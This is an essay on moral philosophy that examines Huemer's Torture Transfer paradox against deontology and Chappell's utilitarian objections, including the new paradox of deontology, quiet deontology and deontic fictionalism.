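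In his main example, Torture Transfer, Mary works at a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are suffering unjust torture by electric current. She can't stop it, but she can turn two dials. One dial increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The other increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. Suppose both prisoners start at pain level 3. Turning the first dial puts A at 4 and B at 1, and turning the second then puts both at 2. Counting less pain as a benefit, the effects are:

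| Mary's action | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | −1 | +2 |
| Turns the second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Turns both | +1 | +1 |

Huemer argues as follows:

1. If it's wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that one does the first, then it's wrong to do both.
2. If Weak Deontology is true, it's wrong for Mary to turn the first dial.
3. If Weak Deontology is true, it's wrong for her to turn the second dial given that she turns the first.
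4. So if Weak Deontology is true, it's wrong for her to turn both.
5. It isn't wrong for her to turn both.
6. So Weak Deontology is false.

Huemer supports premises 2 and 3 by pointing out that turning either dial hurts one innocent prisoner as a means of helping the other. Premise 5 seems right because turning both dials leaves both prisoners better off. If a single dial had the same effect, it would obviously be permissible for Mary to turn it, and Huemer thinks that whether her behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two.

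A deontologist might answer that A would consent to the first dial on condition that Mary also turned the second. Huemer replies that A might be so indignant about the torture that he would agree only to turning the second dial alone, which would help him most. This needn't be irrational, since someone can prefer being punched to being shot without consenting to the punch. In his *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* rejoinder, Caplan compares A to someone who foolishly refuses a vaccination, whom we still have no right to vaccinate. Huemer answers in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that nobody needs a victim's permission to turn down a torture device. Mary can therefore reduce both prisoners' pain without their consent. But on common deontological views, she would need consent to increase one prisoner's pain for the other's sake, so the paradox remains.

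A better reply is that turning either dial is wrong on its own but permissible as part of a plan to turn both. Huemer considers a similar suggestion, that a harm is permissible if it belongs to a set of acts that benefits everyone. He calls this ad hoc and gives cases against it. In one, Mary can't remember whether she or another guard turned the dial that hurt A and helped B. It seems odd that she should have to find out before turning the other dial, because the prisoners are in the same situation either way. In another, Mary turns the two dials ten years apart. Deontologists would say she acts wrongly both times, and Huemer asks why shortening the gap to a second should change that.

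Someone who thinks intentions matter can say that in the version where Mary waits ten years, she had no plan to make it up to A when she first hurt him. The memory case is harder. Deontologists already believe that what we may do can depend on our past, such as whether we made a promise. But as Huemer says, owing something to A doesn't normally entitle Mary to hurt B.

He concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way out of the paradox, and that even people with strong deontological intuitions should take it seriously. He admits that he can't do much to make its verdict on the surgeon more comfortable. Adelstein has since used a new version of the paradox against deontology, in *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*

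### Why Huemer stops short

Huemer still prefers moderate deontology. In his 2021 book, as quoted on Econlib, he says the view requires drawing lines that seem arbitrary and seems to allow cases like Mary's, but he calls its problems "the least bad". Caplan asked why he didn't call the view "rather good". In another *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* reply, Huemer answered that many deontological intuitions lead to paradoxes, not only the ones he has written about.

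He thinks the alternatives are worse. Immanuel Kant held that a ship's captain who has promised to deliver cargo may not throw it overboard in a storm, even if keeping it might sink the ship and drown everyone. Huemer calls this "much crazier than utilitarianism". Utilitarianism faces the counterexamples and also requires people with comfortable lives to keep giving until hardly anyone needs their money more than they do.

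He can hold this view without giving up the special weight he gives to formal intuitions. Only premise 1 of the argument about Mary is a formal intuition. Premises 2 and 3 are about what Weak Deontology implies, and he could suspect that one of them is false without knowing which. He also said in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that the case for consequentialism depended on the results of further work.

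His position is harder to reconcile with another piece of advice in that paper, not to judge an intuition's value as evidence only by how strong it feels. When he feels sympathetic to utilitarianism, the thought of the organ-harvesting doctor stops him. That intuition is strong, and it fits with others, such as that a sheriff shouldn't frame an innocent person. But most of us benefit from a morality that forbids others to harm us and doesn't require us to give away most of our money, and Huemer lists both benefits among possible sources of bias.

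## What matters and what is wrong

Chappell uses one of Huemer's eight cases, the deathbed promise, against deontology. In Huemer's full version, you promise a dying friend who never made a will that his fortune will go to his son. You can keep the promise by telling government officials that this was his wish. You could do more good by saying he wanted the money to go to a charity, but Huemer expects us to think that you shouldn't lie.

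Chappell answers in *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* that keeping the promise can't be more important than the entire lives of many innocent people. He thinks this leaves deontologists with a dilemma. If they say the promise matters more, they are making a claim he calls "completely wild". If they admit the lives matter more but still tell you to keep the promise, their view of what we ought to do is disconnected from what matters. He considers this his most important objection.

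Huemer says only that the charity would do more good. Chappell adds the lives it would save, which is fair. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein puts the cost of saving a life at about $4,500, so a fortune of $45,000 would save ten people. In his variant of the case, you are carrying a dead man's $30,000 to his sons, having promised not to stop for anything, even drowning children, and you pass a pond where 37 children are drowning. Wading in would save them but ruin the money. Adelstein thinks you should obviously wade in, and he can't find a relevant difference between doing that and lying for the charity.

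Huemer would presumably wade in too. He rejects Kant's verdict on the captain and the cargo, so he doesn't believe that promises always matter more than lives. He has to explain why a promise should give way to people on a ship but not to distant strangers. He could say that we may sacrifice other people's property in an emergency in front of us, but may not redirect their money whenever a charity would use it better. Most people believe something like this. But as Huemer himself points out, our intuitions about near and distant suffering conflict, so this distinction is a weak basis for a counterexample.

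### Luck and letting die

Chappell also objects that deontology favours whoever is already well placed. In Transplant, the five patients are dying only because their organs happened to fail rather than the sixth person's. He thinks this is morally arbitrary and asks why they should have to die for it.

A deontologist can agree that nobody deserves organ failure. The constraint forbids killing any of the six for their organs, and it would protect the five equally if the illness had struck someone else. Still, a healthy person gains far more from this protection than someone who needs a transplant. The objection is therefore stronger against people who defend constraints as good for everyone than against those who think your organs are yours however lucky you were to have healthy ones.

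Chappell complains, in a single sentence of his post, that deontology leans too heavily on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Adelstein gives an argument. A doctor is giving a patient an injection that cures in a low dose and kills in a high one. Partway through, she realises that she gave five patients in another room a placebo instead of the medicine they need to survive. If she leaves immediately, she can save them, but the injection will keep running until it reaches the lethal dose. Adelstein thinks she should go, even though her own injection will then kill the patient.

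Many deontologists would agree with him. They commonly allow someone to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, although this also does harm. They object more strongly to using someone's death as a means of saving others, as the surgeon in Transplant does. The doctor gains nothing from her patient's death, so Adelstein's case is a problem only for a deontologist who relies solely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

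### Hoping that others act wrongly

According to Chappell, an impartial observer should want the best outcome. If someone could save five people by wrongly killing one, the observer should therefore hope that they act wrongly. Chappell finds it odd for a moral theory to imply this.

Chappell illustrates the oddness in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). Ard, a deontologist standing near the footbridge, wants the five saved so badly that he can't help shouting "Push!" The man he is shouting at tells him to do it himself. Ard says that he mustn't, because it would be wrong. He admits that it would be just as wrong for the other man, but says that this is no concern of his. Ard's constraint is agent-relative, so it gives each person the aim of not killing anyone *themselves*. Anders, whose constraint is agent-neutral, wants nobody to kill one person to save others, so he shouts "No!"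 and perhaps tackles the pusher. Chappell thinks both are misguided but finds Anders more principled.

Readers defended Ard in the comments. One imagined six people who each want to murder someone for fun, where the sixth murder, if successful, will make the other five fail. You could prefer that only the sixth succeed without liking it. Chappell agreed that any impartial bystander should apparently have this preference, and said he wasn't sure how to reconcile it with what he thought deontologists should say about other cases. This concession is significant because the sixth murder is plainly wrong, yet there seems to be nothing odd about preferring it to five others.

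Another reader suggested that Ard may also have a duty not to let someone die as a means, and so must stop the push even though he wishes he didn't have to. Chappell accepted that Ard could say this. He added that Ard would then have to regret being close enough to help, while Anders would be glad of it.

### The new paradox of deontology

Anders avoids this objection, but Chappell has another one for him. It develops a puzzle from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which Chappell summarises in *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016). If murder is so terrible, why shouldn't we minimise the number of murders, even by committing one to prevent five? A deontologist can answer that each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts. This answer isn't enough for Chappell's version, which concerns what everyone should prefer, including bystanders.

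He published a first attempt in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), later withdrew one of its cases, and gave a better argument in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five people are each about to murder a different victim. A sixth person, Protagonist, may be able to prevent this by killing someone else. Chappell compares four outcomes:

- **Five Killings:** Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders happen.
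- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** Protagonist kills one person, which prevents the five murders.
- **Failed Prevention:** Protagonist kills one person for the same reason, but the five murders happen anyway.
- **Six Killings:** Protagonist kills one person for fun, and the five murders happen too.

He uses "vastly" to mean by more than the difference that one extra murder usually makes. The argument then goes:

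1. If Protagonist shouldn't kill one to prevent five murders, we should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. We should vastly prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
4. So if Protagonist shouldn't kill, we should vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
5. But we shouldn't vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings, because they differ by one ordinary murder.
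6. So it's false that Protagonist shouldn't kill.

Premise 2 seems undeniable, since Failed Prevention contains the same killing by Protagonist plus five more murders. Premise 3 is plausible because the same six people die either way, and wanting to save lives is no worse a motive than wanting to have fun.

Suppose each ordinary murder adds 1 to how bad an outcome is, so that Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6. By premise 1, One Killing to Prevent Five must score more than 5. By premise 3, Failed Prevention can score at most 6. Failed Prevention is therefore less than 1 point worse than One Killing to Prevent Five, although five more people die in it. Chappell concludes that deontologists, despite starting out by taking killing extremely seriously, cannot care much whether those five people live.

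Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who defends constraints, accepts premise 1. He thinks that when only a wrongful killing could save the five, "the damage has been done", and killing another person makes things worse. Chappell replies that if the damage is done before the five die, saving them achieves little, which is the conclusion he finds unacceptable.

Anders might do better to deny that all these preferences come from a single ranking. Before Protagonist acts, Anders hopes that he won't kill. Once Protagonist has killed, Anders hopes very strongly that the killing works. Chappell supports premise 2 partly by asking what we should hope for at this later stage. If the benefits of a wrongful killing count only after someone has committed it, Anders can have both hopes without putting the four outcomes in one order. But then he can't say in advance how the outcomes compare overall. This would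 be uncomfortable for Huemer, who is confident that "better than" is transitive. Huemer already admits, though, that deontology leads to paradoxes, including his own about the prison guard and the two dials, and he may see Chappell's as another.

Most deontologists seem to reject premise 1 instead. *Preference and Prevention* (2022), Nanyang Technological University's abstract of a talk by Chappell, defends the premise by arguing that a constraint matters only if we should generally want people to respect it. In a later post, *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, he calls deontologists who accept this "robust" and those who reject it "quiet". A quiet deontologist thinks you mustn't kill one person to save five, but that everyone else may hope you do. Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper took the quiet view. One journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting"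 on the ground that all contemporary deontologists take that view.

Chappell's January 2022 list includes both the new paradox and the objection about hoping that others act wrongly, but no deontologist faces both, because the paradox applies only to robust deontologists and only quiet ones have to hope for wrongdoing. If Chappell's report is representative, few deontologists hold the view that the paradox refutes, and most of his case depends on how bad the quiet view is.

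Chappell thinks quiet deontology has strange results in politics. Suppose a robot will push the man off the footbridge if most onlookers vote for it, and the onlookers are one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists. Chappell argues that the deontologists should abstain, since they want the five saved and object only to taking part in the killing themselves. He thinks they should also stop opposing policies they consider wrong but beneficial, such as legal kidney markets. A deontologist who accepts a duty not to let people die as a means could vote against pushing, but she would be hoping to lose the vote.

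### Are rightness and importance separate?

Quiet deontologists can also answer the dilemma about the deathbed promise by saying that the lives matter more but you should keep the promise anyway, because what is right and what is important are different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes deontology as a kind of theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling defend it in the manner of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose leading idea is that the right is independent of the good. There is no record of Huemer giving Chappell the quiet deontologists' reply.

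In *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021), Chappell argues that deontologists win a "merely verbal victory" if they call it wrong to kill to save five people but accept that we should all want you to do it. Calling the act wrong is then like calling it dishonourable under a code of honour that nobody has reason to care about. He compares a dieter looking at chocolate cake. She can feel tempted and still be committed to the diet, but if she thinks eating the cake would be better all things considered, she must think the diet matters less. Similarly, he argues, a deontologist can feel the pull of saving the five, but can't prefer the killing overall and still take the constraint against it seriously.

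One of Chappell's readers, defending Kant, replied that obligation *is* what matters morally. On this account, we prefer fewer deaths out of natural affection for other people, which has no moral authority. This view is consistent but hard to accept, since concern for people's lives seems to be more than a feeling we can set aside when deciding what we ought to do.

The philosopher Chris Howard, whom Chappell discusses in the same post, has a more attractive reply. He says that our reasons not to kill a person come from the value of that person, not the value of an outcome, so they needn't match our reasons for preferring one outcome to another. On this view, someone who refuses to push is thinking about the man on the bridge rather than their own moral purity. Chappell answers that reasons for acting could still give us matching reasons for preferring. That is true, but Howard's reply requires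 only that they might not.

The reader who asked whether Chappell was merely expressing disbelief came close to the main issue. After Chappell answered, the reader said they had thought both sides agreed on "what fundamentally matters". Both sides do agree that losing ten lives is worse than breaking a promise. But if "matters more" also means "should decide what you do", a deontologist will deny that the lives always matter more, and that denial will sound much less implausible.

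### What "wrong" means

In *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer*, Chappell says he is interested in how strong our reasons for action are. He thinks we can define "wrong" in terms of those reasons in more than one way. A wrong act might be one we don't have most reason to do, or one we would be blameworthy for doing. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell (2020) argues that consequentialists can combine the insights of views that require the best outcome, views that require only a good enough one, and views that merely rank acts as better or worse.

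This helps with some of Huemer's cases. When John gives Sue a cookie he would have enjoyed slightly more than she will, a utilitarian can say that he had slightly more reason to keep it but that nobody should blame him. The act is "wrong" only in a sense that hardly amounts to criticism. The professor who gives away half of a modest income needn't be blameworthy either. The surgeon's case is harder, because utilitarianism implies that he has most reason to kill, given what the example stipulates.

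Chappell suspects that Huemer starts from an indefinable property of wrongness and infers decisive reasons from it. To reconcile their views, he suggests that Huemer could keep the property but drop the inference. Killing the patient would still be wrong in Huemer's sense, but this would give the surgeon no good reason to let five people die. Chappell is curious whether Huemer is open to this, but no answer from Huemer is on record.

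The compromise would be lopsided, because Huemer would keep the word "wrong" but concede to Chappell on what to do. Huemer also may not be inferring what you should do from what is wrong. In several of his cases, including the surgeon and the deathbed promise, he asks what you *should* do and doesn't use the word "wrong". If it seems to him directly that you shouldn't kill the patient, he has no such inference to give up.

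Chappell anticipates something like this. He says that most intuitions against utilitarianism may concern what we "morally" ought to do in some restricted sense, rather than what we have most reason to do. When he asks himself what we have most reason to do, his intuitions about cases overwhelmingly favour utilitarianism, though he allows that he may be unusual. This is the weakest part of his argument, because other people can ask themselves the same question and get a different answer. Someone who thinks the surgeon shouldn't kill is likely to think that the surgeon has most reason not to. There is no record of Huemer making this reply either, but it fits the way he words his examples.

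### Wrong according to a fiction

Chappell (2023), in *Deontic Fictionalism*, describes another way to keep the language of deontology without its theory. He begins with the norm "Don't violate rights, even if you think it's for the best." Like Hare, he accepts such norms for their good effects. Deontologists also accept this norm, but they think we have reason to respect rights apart from those effects. Chappell suspects that many people become deontologists because they like the norm and assume that accepting it commits them to the deontologists' explanation.

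Chappell compares deontic fictionalists to religious fictionalists, who don't believe their religion is literally true but take part in its practices because they find them worthwhile. A deontic fictionalist behaves as if deontology were true. She can say that it's wrong to push the man off the footbridge, meaning that it's wrong *according to the fiction of deontology*, while believing that there is always most reason to do what is best. Chappell thinks this might mislead people less than stating her real theory, which they could mistake for permission to break rules whenever it seemed useful.

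This goes further than the reconciliation he offered Huemer, which allowed that acts could really be wrong in Huemer's sense, though their wrongness gave us no reason to avoid them. On the fictionalist view, nothing needs to be wrong in that sense, but we have practical reasons to keep talking and acting as if some things were. Huemer, who believes in objective moral truths, would hardly be satisfied with a pretence. Fictionalism also wouldn't help with the surgeon, since the stipulations remove the bad effects that make the norm useful. The fictionalist would call the killing wrong and still think that the surgeon had most reason to do it.

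Chappell prefers to do without the fiction and to follow good norms while being open about why they are good. One commenter, Geoffrey Miller, worried that most people who tried this would use it to excuse whatever suited them, and thought the fiction would restrain them better. Chappell replied that this might be true of most people, but that discovering the practical basis of a good norm needn't weaken one's attachment to it. He added that his wife finds it funny how strongly he, a utilitarian, dislikes any kind of dishonesty.
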